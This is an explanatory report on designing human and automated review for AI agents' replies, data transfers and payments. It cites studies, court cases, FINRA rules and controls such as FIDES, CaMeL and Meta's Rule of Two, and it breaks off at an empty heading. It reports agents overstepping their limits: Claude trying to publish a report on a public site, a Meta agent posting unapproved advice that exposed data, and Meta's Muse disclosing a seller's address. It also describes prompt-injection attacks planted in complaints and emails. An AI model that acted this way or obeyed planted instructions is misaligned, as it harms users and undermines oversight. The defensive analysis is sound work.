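Biro and colleagues tested this kind of review in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four drafts contained significant errors. One had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. A third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

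PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports how well 20 physicians caught errors in four faulty drafts. On average they caught about 33 per cent of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error. Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share, 13.6 per cent, but the physicians were working in their own field and had only 18 drafts to read.

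Between 35 and 45 per cent of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65 per cent missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A company that treated edits as proof of careful review would have misjudged those physicians.

Ninety per cent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 per cent believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that possible reasons for the misses include automation bias and workload. They also note that most of the drafts were fine, which may have made the physicians less vigilant.

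This was a small study in one region, and no real patient was at risk. All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how many similar mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. A support employee may also find it easier to look up a returns policy than to recognise a diabetic emergency. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the test drafts were faulty, and rarer errors are easier to miss. The one-third catch rate is more relevant to customer messages than anything measured on coding commands, but it still comes from medicine.

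Studies of AI drafts in working clinics commonly measure editing and message length, which give some indication of how much work review takes but reveal little about missed errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. In real-world pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies and didn't consistently save time, although many clinicians felt that their workload had eased. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, presented in 2026, also found that drafts could add editing work, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies*. A company that chooses draft review shouldn't assume that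 checking a reply will be much quicker than writing one.

### What each design would cost

Suppose the shop's agent writes 1,000 replies a week, 20 of them bad, and checking a reply takes an employee two minutes and costs $1. The list for exception review contains 150 replies, including 12 of the bad ones. Sample review covers 5 per cent of all replies. These numbers are invented, but the table uses the physicians' catch rate of one-third.

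| Design | Weekly cost | Bad replies stopped | Bad replies sent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Draft review | $1,000 | 7 | 13 |
| Exception review | $150 | 4 | 16 |
| Sample review | $50 | 0 | 20 |

Draft review costs $850 more than exception review and stops about 2.7 more bad replies, or $319 for each additional one. That would be too much if most of those replies gave a wrong delivery date, but it could be well worth paying if they disclosed medical details. Two minutes may also be too short to check a reply. Checking the coffee machine reply meant opening five records, and if every reply took ten minutes to check, draft review would cost $5,000 a week.

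Sample review would find a bad reply only about once every three weeks. It is more likely to catch an error that the agent keeps repeating. Each time the agent sends the same false statement, there is a 1 in 60 chance that a reviewer will read that reply and notice the error (0.05 × ⅓). The shop would have a 50 per cent chance of discovering the error after about 41 customers had received it, and a 95 per cent chance after about 180. These figures assume that each reading is an independent chance to notice, but a reviewer who believes the false statement herself may miss it every time.

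### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Its answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel, so a reviewer who opened the link could have seen the contradiction.

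Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the lower fare within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, and that the duty required it to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate.

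Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the argument implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for all information on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page.

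The correct page did not excuse the airline either, because Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A company therefore can't rely on customers to review its chatbot's messages. The tribunal also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. It awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

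A company might not have to pay for its chatbot's false statements if it had tested the chatbot and reviewed its replies, because negligent misrepresentation requires a lack of reasonable care. The tribunal did not say how much testing or review would be enough. Air Canada also presented a weak case, giving no information about how its chatbot worked and relying on contract terms it didn't produce. *A Word of Caution*, a note by the Canadian law firm McMillan, points out that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. Whether it did probably wouldn't have changed the result, since the tribunal held the company to the same standard for a static page.

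### Rules for US broker-dealers

American securities firms reviewed messages to customers long before they had AI agents. Broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, must follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body.

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* (Rule 2210) sorts written messages by audience. A message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication. A registered principal, a supervisor with the required FINRA registration, generally must approve it before the firm uses it. The rule makes exceptions for posts in interactive online forums and for messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. For each approved message, the firm must record the principal's name and the date.

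A shop could apply this distinction to its standard replies. If it sends the same paragraph about returns to 5,000 customers, a manager can spend an hour checking it once, which costs a cent or less per customer. The agent would then insert the approved paragraph instead of writing its own.

A message to 25 or fewer retail investors in the same period counts as correspondence and comes under FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, or Rule 3110. Firms may send some correspondence without reviewing it first, but they then have to train staff in the firm's procedures, document the training and check that staff follow the procedures. Their reviews must identify certain matters, including customer complaints and instructions. This resembles a mix of exception and sample review.

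Rule 3110 also requires a record of each review that identifies the reviewer, the message, the date and any action the firm took on a significant problem. Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." A principal may delegate some of the work but remains responsible for it. Bond Case Briefs' *SEC OKs FINRA's New Supervisory Rules* (2014) explains that a firm may screen its email against a list of words, but that the supervisor is responsible for any deficiency in the criteria. For example, the supervisor would be responsible if the list included "guaranteed profit" but missed a broker's message saying "you can't lose".

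Chatbot messages are hard to place in these categories. FINRA says they may count as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their nature and the number of recipients. A chatbot's answer to one investor looks like correspondence. If the chatbot gives 30 investors the same answer in a month, that answer may become a retail communication, which a principal may have needed to approve before the first investor saw it.

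In July 2026, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposed to end the general requirement for approval before use. It cited the difficulty of applying the categories to AI-generated messages, and the speed and volume of those messages. Firms would write their own procedures to decide which retail communications need approval first, based on factors such as how complex the product is, whether the message recommends an investment and whether it includes performance figures. Firms would still be responsible for meeting the same content standards. In the terms used here, the proposal would replace draft review with exception review for messages to large audiences. FINRA asked for comments by 11 September 2026.

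The notice also offers some evidence of how well approval works. Between 2023 and 2025, FINRA received 1,315 filings of retail communications in which investment funds published their own performance rankings or comparisons. A principal, who is a qualified supervisor, had to approve each communication before the firm filed it, yet 176 of them, or about 13 per cent, did not comply with the rules. FINRA considers that rate relatively low. The notice doesn't give the number of noncompliant drafts that principals had already stopped, so we can't calculate what share they missed.

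FINRA has so far offered firms questions to consider about AI agents instead of specific requirements. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, or disclose sensitive data, and that their decisions may be hard to trace when a task has many steps. It says firms may wish to consider where to place a person in the loop, how to monitor an agent's access to data, how to track its decisions and how to restrict what it can do. FINRA has also invited firms to describe how they use agents, and InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* noted that formal rule changes had yet to appear. Existing rules already hold a broker-dealer responsible for every message its agent sends to investors, but until those changes appear, the firm must decide for itself which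 messages a principal should read first.

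## Review of where data is sent

The shop's agent sends information to customers, passes tickets to the warehouse, files reports on a shared drive and gives outside suppliers the data they work with. Data routing is an agent's choice of which record, file, ticket or message goes to which person or system. An agent can route data badly even when everything it sends is accurate.

### Data, source, recipient and purpose

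Suppose the customer with the cracked coffee machine wrote that hot water had burned his hand, and that the burn was healing slowly because he has diabetes. The shop pays an outside analytics supplier to count common complaints in its support transcripts, and the agent is about to send the supplier the week's transcripts, including his.

A reviewer needs to see the data, its source, the recipient and the purpose together to judge this transfer. The request "Send transcript 5512 to the analytics supplier" looks routine because the shop sends transcripts there every week. If the request showed the health details but not the recipient, she might assume they were going to the product safety team, which ought to see them. The source matters because the customer mentioned his diabetes to get help with a dangerous machine. The purpose matters because counting cracked tanks doesn't require knowing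 who has diabetes, though investigating burns might require knowing about the injury.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise advises companies to show reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. It warns that disclosure "cannot always be undone". The supplier might delete the transcript if the shop asked, but the shop can't check every backup or make an analyst forget what she read. OpenAI also advises companies to limit what the agent can read, because the agent might disclose the same record through another permitted route.

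### Settling ordinary transfers by rule

A person doesn't need to judge most transfers if the shop has labelled its data and decided who may receive data with each label. A data label records what kind of information something contains or who may read it. A destination permission lists the labels a recipient may receive. The shop's rules might look like this.

| Data label | Product safety team | Analytics supplier | Public website |
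|---|---|---|---|
| Product information | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Order details | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Health details | Allow | Ask | Deny |
| Passwords and access keys | Deny | Deny | Deny |

When a record has several labels, the software applies the strictest verdict. The customer's transcript contains order details and health details, so the software holds it. The agent could then propose a version without the sentence about diabetes and the burn, and the software would check that version and send it without human review.

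Suppose a shop sends a supplier 2,000 transcripts a week, and 60 of them contain health details. If the transcripts are labeled correctly, the software can send the other 1,940 immediately. If removing a sentence or two makes 50 of the 60 acceptable to send, a person has to review only the remaining ten. In one of those, the supplier may be studying burns at the shop's request and need the injuries but not the names. A table of labels can't settle that case, because the decision depends on what the supplier will use the data for.

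An AI reviewer could help find such exceptions, but OpenAI advises against relying on it alone to prevent anything that must never happen automatically.

### A failed upload at Anthropic

An agent that can't send data to the intended destination may try an inappropriate one. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried and failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode, whose classifier reviews such actions, blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

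The second attempt was dangerous only because of where it would send the report. The report and the purpose were the same in both attempts, so a reviewer who had approved "share the report" might have thought that approval covered the second attempt.

By default, auto mode's classifier treats only the agent's current code project as trusted. A company can add its own storage, code accounts and internal services, and the classifier treats everything else as external. Anthropic later added rules about where data may go, which treat secrets separately from other confidential information. Before the agent sends code to a shared project, the software also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. It checks only at the time of the transfer, so the code is not protected if somebody later makes a private project public.

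The classifier missed 5.7 per cent of the synthetic data leaks in Anthropic's test. That rate is a better guide to how often it misses a bad destination than one success is. The test included leaks that don't look like uploads, such as passwords embedded in web addresses. If an agent visits such an address, whoever runs the site receives the password. Destination rules therefore have to cover web lookups as well as emails and files.

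### Labels that follow the data

A label on a transcript does little good if the agent copies a sentence about diabetes into an unlabeled summary. Under information-flow control, anything the agent produces at any step inherits the labels of the material it used, and the software allows a transfer only if the destination may receive data with those labels.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES in which a label can be a set of authorised readers. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, and R(y) the set who may read y, then the readers of anything made from both are

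R(x) ∩ R(y),

meaning the people who appear in both sets. A transfer passes only if every recipient is among them. Suppose support staff and the product safety team may read the transcript, while support staff and the analytics supplier may read the order record. A summary that uses both can go only to support staff.

Labels can also record whether data came from a trusted source. This protects against planted instructions (prompt injection), such as the line "email all transcripts to this address" in a complaint.

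CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) guards against this by dividing the work between two language models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, while the other reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools. A separate program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the company's policy before every tool call. The planted line reaches only the model that can't send email, though the attacker could still distort a summary that model writes.

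FIDES is more flexible. It hides untrusted text from the planning model unless that model can't continue without reading it. Once the model has read the text, the software restricts what the agent may do. The planning model can also send a separate model a narrow question, such as whether a transcript mentions an injury, and accept only a yes or no. A planted instruction can still change that answer, but it can't use a yes or no to pass along an attacker's email address.

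### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks for agents. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking the agent.

| Type of work | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
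| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four types of work, the ordinary agent completed 84 per cent of tasks without checks and 42 per cent with them. FIDES completed 50 per cent with checks, recovering some of the work that they would otherwise have blocked. Without checks, 152 attacks on the ordinary agent succeeded. With checks, none did, after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark had scored wrongly.

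FIDES recovers more of the loss when it uses a stronger model. It beat the ordinary agent with checks by about 16 percentage points with OpenAI's o1, compared with 8 with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, so the table may overstate the loss for a company using a current one.

Accounts differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which studies planted instructions that pass from one agent to another, calls the loss "comparatively modest". *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a loss of up to 30 per cent on AgentDojo, citing the original work on both CaMeL and FIDES.

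Kolluri and colleagues also argue that counting only completed tasks misses a benefit of labels. They say companies already ask a person to approve an agent's consequential actions, and a system with labels has to ask only when it can't show that an action complies with policy. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked about every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals, on average, across the tasks it completed. Adding labels and policy checks cut that to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8.

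PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES by telling the planning model what the policies are, so that it can look for a way to comply with them. It can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of data. Suppose an email lists ten jobs. An agent that read the list as untrusted text would need approval for each job, but a person who vouched for the email would answer only once. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 per cent against 75.7).

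Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out a matching option to release private data for general use. They argue that whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation, so a person should approve each transfer. The shop's reviewer might let the supplier have one transcript for the burns study, but that approval shouldn't make information about the customer's diabetes available for every later report.

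Companies can draw only limited conclusions from these tests, because the tests involved no real reviewers and Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person asked to approve an attacker's action will stop it. That assumption is optimistic, given that Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

The policy was also designed to stop attacks rather than honest mistakes. It let a tool send data out if every recipient was allowed to read it, or if no untrusted material had influenced the decision to send it. Under the second condition, an agent that misunderstood a manager's instruction could send health details to the wrong supplier. To prevent this, a shop would have to check the recipient's permission every time, which would block more transfers or lead to more requests for approval.

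### The Rule of Two

A company can apply a simpler test before it builds any of this. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties that are dangerous in combination:

- the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

An agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session. If it needs all three without starting a new session, Meta says it should not operate autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

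Sending transcripts to the supplier has all three properties. Anyone can write to customer support, the transcripts contain private data, and the agent sends them outside the company. The shop could remove the third property by letting the agent send data only to recipients the shop has already approved, or by having a person check each message first. In Meta's example of an email assistant, either measure is enough. A person is therefore most useful when the agent has to choose a recipient the shop hasn't already approved.

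An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that researches something on the internet, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The agent must not be able to switch back, because an instruction planted during the research could then make it send out internal data.

Meta presents the rule as a way to reduce the worst effects of prompt injection. It says the rule doesn't sufficiently protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design that follows it can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. An agent that reads only trusted files has just two of the properties, but it can still send the right file to the wrong person.

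### An unapproved post at Meta

The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which draws on internal communications and an incident report, says that in March 2026 a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) says that only the engineer was meant to see the answer.

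The advice was wrong, and an employee followed it. For almost two hours, Meta employees could see company and user data they weren't authorized to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

Meta confirmed the incident but said "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. A spokesperson told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have prevented the exposure by making other checks.

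The agent made a routing error when it sent an answer for one person to a whole forum. But no published account describes sensitive data in the post itself, so a rule that checked the post's labels might well have let it through. Holding the post for approval would have kept it off the forum if the engineer had rejected it, but if he had thought the advice was sound, he could have approved it with the same result. The last chance to prevent the exposure came when the employee changed the system, and a second person's review of that change might have helped more than a review of the post.

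### When the labels are wrong

Rules about where data may be sent depend on accurate labels. Software that identifies health data by looking for words such as "insulin" would miss a message in which a customer says his sugar has been all over the place. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its authorised readers, but acknowledge that someone may have shared the email more widely.

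If the shop's labelling software recognised 90 per cent of the 60 transcripts with health details, it would miss six a week, and about 300 a year would go to the supplier automatically. A person reading all 2,000 transcripts could do worse. At the one-third catch rate of the physicians who checked AI-drafted replies, she would miss 40 a week. The software is more likely to repeat its mistakes, though, so the shop should regularly have someone read a sample of the transcripts it cleared.

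Labels can also be too strict. If the software wrongly marked 5 per cent of the other 1,940 transcripts, it would hold 97 harmless ones along with 54 that contained health details. Inherited labels make this worse because a weekly summary made from all 2,000 transcripts would carry the health label, and need a person's approval for release, even if its only content was that 41 tanks had cracked.

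### Harmless transfers that add up

Suppose a reviewer lets the supplier have the burn transcripts for its study after the agent has removed the names, leaving only each buyer's town and order date. The rules allow the supplier to receive order details, so it already has the names, towns and order dates of the 300 people who bought the faulty machines. If the buyers were spread at random over 60 towns and ten dates, about 61 per cent of them would be the only buyer with their combination of town and date ((1 − 1/600)²⁹⁹). The supplier could match each of these buyers' transcripts to a name by comparing the two files.

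FIDES would combine the labels if the agent merged the files itself, but it can't track what the supplier does with them. The reviewer needs to see what the recipient already has, so the shop should keep a record of earlier transfers to each destination.

An agent can reveal confidential information without sending the protected data. If it contacts the supplier's injury specialist only when a customer reports a burn, even an empty message discloses that someone was hurt. Costa and colleagues say FIDES doesn't prevent these indirect leaks. Preventing them would essentially mean barring the agent from any action that outsiders can see after it reads something confidential, which would make it useless for most support work.

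### Whose approval counts

Approval requests usually go to whoever is using the agent, and that person may have no right to release the data. If a marketing manager asks for the complaint analysis, the software may prompt her to include or omit the health details. She wants the report finished and probably doesn't know what the shop told customers about how it would use their messages.

The shop could name an owner for each label and send the request to that person. Its privacy lead would decide about health details even if the marketing manager had already said yes. This is slower, and a file with several labels may need more than one approval. If the owner is away, the request should go to a named deputy instead of back to the person who wants the data.

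Sometimes the only person who can properly agree to share data is outside the company. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, reports that Meta's Muse agent gave a seller's home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge. The recipient and purpose could have looked ordinary to a reviewer, because a buyer needs an address to collect something. But nobody asked the seller, who might have preferred to meet in a car park.

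## Review of payments and other financial actions

A payment is easier to check than an email or a data transfer because the company already has most of the facts needed to check it, such as the price it agreed, the goods it received and the account it usually pays. Many companies use maker-checker for payments, which requires one person to prepare a payment and another to approve it. An agent can prepare a payment in place of a clerk, but it is much less clear that the agent can count as one of the two people.

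### An invoice for 500 tanks

Suppose the shop orders 500 replacement tanks for its coffee machines at $24 each. The warehouse counts only 480 on arrival. A week later the supplier emails an invoice for all 500, or $12,000, with a note that it has changed banks. An agent then handles the invoice.

| Step | What a fixed rule can decide | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Whether the invoice agrees with the order and the delivery | Whether to pay for part of a delivery |
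| Check bank details | That no money goes to a changed account until someone confirms it | Whether the supplier really confirmed the change |
| Apply limits | Whether the payment exceeds a single or running limit | Whether to make an exception |
| Approve | Who may approve, and that she did not request the payment | Whether the shop should pay |
| Pay | Whether the instruction is the one she approved | Nothing |
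| Reconcile | Whether the bank's records agree with the approved payments | What caused any difference |

Accountants call the first step a three-way match. Here the price agrees but the quantity doesn't, so the software caps the payment at $11,520, the price of 480 tanks. The match depends on reliable records, so the delivery count should come from the warehouse. If the agent had both placed the order and recorded the delivery, the documents might agree only because the agent wrote two of the three.

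The new bank account is the most dangerous part of the invoice. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have broken into its email. An employee should phone the supplier on a number the shop had before the note arrived, since replying to the email or calling the number on the invoice could reach the fraudster. The agent should not be able to edit the supplier file, because it reads emails from strangers and one of them may contain planted instructions. The hold should also cover recent changes to a supplier's phone number. Otherwise a fraudster could change the number first and the bank account two weeks later.

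Payment limits, like refund limits, need to cap the running total as well as each payment. A limit of $10,000 a week for each supplier would stop the third $4,900 invoice in a week, even if each invoice is under the limit for a single payment. The software should also keep a total for each bank account, because one fraudster can invoice under several names. It has to include payments still in progress in these totals. If it counts only completed payments and ten requests arrive together, it will treat each one as the first of the week.

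The manager who approves the $11,520 has to judge what can't be checked against the records, such as whether the tanks fit the machines. The payment program then sends exactly what she approved. The next morning, someone reconciles the approved payments with the bank's record of money leaving the account. Under the cost rule for approval gates, small invoices may not justify the manager's time.

### Who counts as a second party

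Maker-checker guards against honest mistakes. It also guards against fraud, because a dishonest employee has to recruit a colleague. When the maker is an agent, maker-checker doesn't automatically provide either protection.

An agent acts on somebody's instructions, so the maker is the agent together with anyone who can steer it, including the employee who asked for the payment and the administrator who can rewrite the agent's instructions. Suppose a purchasing manager tells the agent to pay a company that her brother owns, then approves the agent's proposal. The log lists a maker and a checker, but one person made the whole decision. She might still catch an error by the agent, such as an extra zero.

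To decide whether two parties are separate, a company can ask whether one dishonest person, or one mistake, could get a payment past both.

| Maker | Checker | Could one dishonest employee succeed? | Could one mistake pass both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The employee who instructed it | Yes | Yes, if the mistake was in her instruction |
| Agent | A different employee | Not without steering or deceiving the checker | Yes, if both rely on the same wrong information |
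| Agent | Another agent on the same model, with the same administrator | Yes, if the employee is the administrator | Probably, if the model tends to make it |
| Agent | Another agent on the same model, with a separate administrator | Only with a request that misleads both | Probably, if the model tends to make it |

If two agents run on the same model but have different passwords and administrators, a thief who takes control of one doesn't gain control of the other. But a misleading invoice that fools one is likely to fool the other. Using different models may help, though people and classifiers also tended to miss the same dangerous commands in Anthropic's tests.

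Agents can also give the checker many more payments to review. A clerk might prepare 40 a day and an agent 4,000. If an agent misreads one invoice from a supplier, it may misread all of that supplier's invoices. A manager who checks each payment separately might not notice anything odd, so she also needs to see the payment totals for each supplier.

### The Revlon payment

Three people can also provide no more of a check on a payment than one. In August 2020 Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them almost $900 million of its own money. Jesse Furman (2021), the federal judge who tried the resulting lawsuit, traces the error step by step in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

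The easiest way to pay the interest in Citibank's software was to enter the whole loan as though Revlon were repaying it, then direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal account so that it never left the bank. The bank's manual required three fields to be set to that account, but the maker, the employee who entered the payment, set only one. Under Citibank's "six-eye" procedure, a checker then reviewed the entry and a senior manager gave final approval. All three believed that one field was enough. The senior manager wrote, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash," meaning that it would go to the internal account.

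The software then warned the checker that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't show how much. He expected the interest to leave, so he clicked "yes".

A fourth reviewer with the same belief would have approved the payment too. A fixed rule might have stopped it, because Revlon had supplied only the money for the interest, and software could have compared that sum with the amount about to go out. Citibank had also sent the lenders notices of what to expect. It notified one lender of a payment of $29,544.59 and then paid that lender $3,411,436.99, a discrepancy anyone could have seen without understanding the three fields.

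The checker who had let the mistake through was also the one who found it. He had looked at the settings for the payment the evening before. At about nine the next morning, he began his routine comparison of expected and actual payments, which let him see where the money had gone. By 9:37 he had emailed the senior manager that the principal seemed to have gone out. A company that can't afford another reviewer may still gain a lot by giving its only reviewer a second source of information.

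Even then, the team took several hours to recognize its own mistake. The senior manager told colleagues that the software was not working properly, and only later learned that the settings were wrong. Lenders who had received more than $500 million refused to return it. Furman ruled that they could keep the money because it paid a real debt and they had no notice of the mistake. An appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2022, partly because the loan wasn't due for another three years, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022).

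### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup meant to credit a customer's account with $280 but credited it with $81 trillion. Fortune (2025), citing a Financial Times report, says that a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit appeared. Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later.

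No money left the bank. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the error was between two internal ledger accounts, that Citigroup's detective controls found it promptly, and that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. This is a fair defence of the whole system, but not of the two people who were supposed to check the entry. The sum was more than one and a half times the combined value of all the companies in the S&P 500 share index, so a rule with almost any upper limit would have held the entry.

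The third employee, like the Revlon checker on the second morning, looked at the result of the transaction instead of the request for it. Neither case shows how often an ordinary second check works, because newspapers don't report the thousands of errors that such checks stop. Lake cites an internal report that counted 10 near misses of at least $1 billion at Citigroup in 2024 and 13 the year before. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but recovers it, so all of these errors had passed the checks before processing.

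The case also shows why an agent's access to the accounts needs review even when it can't send money. A wrong ledger entry can hide a missing payment, or make an empty account appear to have enough money for the next payment.

### Whether a second check makes people careless

An employee who knows that a colleague will check her work may take less care over it. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one done alone. Experiments suggest that the risk is greater with the colleague who checks second.

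Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to find target letters in 320 images, a tenth of which contained one. The task imitated reading mammograms. In the first experiment, two people checked the same images without seeing each other's findings. Each searched for about as long as people working alone. Together they found 71 per cent of the targets, compared with 40 per cent for a person alone.

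In the second experiment, the first checkers knew that a partner would see their marks. The second checkers saw marks that Cymek had scripted, supposedly from a highly reliable partner. The first checkers spent an average of 8.9 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone and 7.0 for the second checkers. Only the difference between the first and second checkers was statistically significant. Knowing that someone would check their work didn't make the first checkers careless, and it may have made them more careful.

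When Cymek stopped supplying the marks for the last quarter of the images, the pairs still found 67 per cent of the targets, compared with 36 per cent for people alone, so the second check was useful. But in an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, people had two other tasks to do at the same time, and the second checkers cut their effort considerably. A supervisor who approves payments between phone calls is closer to the situation in that earlier experiment.

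When an agent is the maker, the checker is a person reviewing a machine's work. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch tested a similar arrangement in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), with 42 students who looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's marks were complete for the first three-quarters of the session, but then it missed five defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while students checking after the robot found 3.3.

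The two groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered nearly the same share of it. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students who followed the robot looked at the boards without really taking in what they saw. If so, a log of how long a supervisor spends on each payment would not reveal the problem.

The evidence is modest. The reported test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.03 on a one-sided test but about 0.07 on a two-sided one, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The students had no money at stake and were searching pictures instead of comparing invoices. The robot and the person together still seem to have done better than a person alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects in the session, so if nobody removed a correct mark, the pair would miss an average of 1.7, compared with about 19 for a person alone. If the second checkers had been as alert as the people working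 alone, the pair would have missed only 0.8.

Loafing therefore roughly doubled a small number of misses. A company could hide the agent's conclusion until the checker has recorded her own. This fits the advice on anchoring, but Cymek's pairs found about as many targets whether or not the second person saw the first person's marks. The larger danger is that a company sees how rarely the agent errs and cuts the time for the second check.

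### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which an agent called Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices. In the first phase, Claudius had lost money, partly by giving discounts to almost anyone who asked. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs therefore added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as a manager. Seymour Cash set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions.

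Seymour refused more than 100 requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic points out that both gave up all of the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only some. The shops began to make money, perhaps "in spite of the CEO, rather than because of it".

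Anthropic says Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. It also suspects that training the model to be helpful led the agents to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. An employee once proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour approved it, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

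The ratio alone can't prove that the manager was too lenient, because some customers presumably deserved their refunds. Anthropic also changed several other things during the experiment, including the models and the tools. It doesn't report trying a manager on a different model, so shared blind spots are a plausible but untested explanation. A newer model might also refuse more of the requests.

Anthropic says the most helpful change was a procedure that told Claudius to look up prices and delivery times with its research tools before making a customer an offer. This led to higher prices and more realistic delivery dates. Anthropic also gave Claudius a tool that always displayed what each item had cost. Throughout, Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to be involved in every purchase. In the coffee machine shop, a rule that compares each refund with the price paid would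 similarly be more dependable than a second agent told to be strict.

### What a signed mandate fixes

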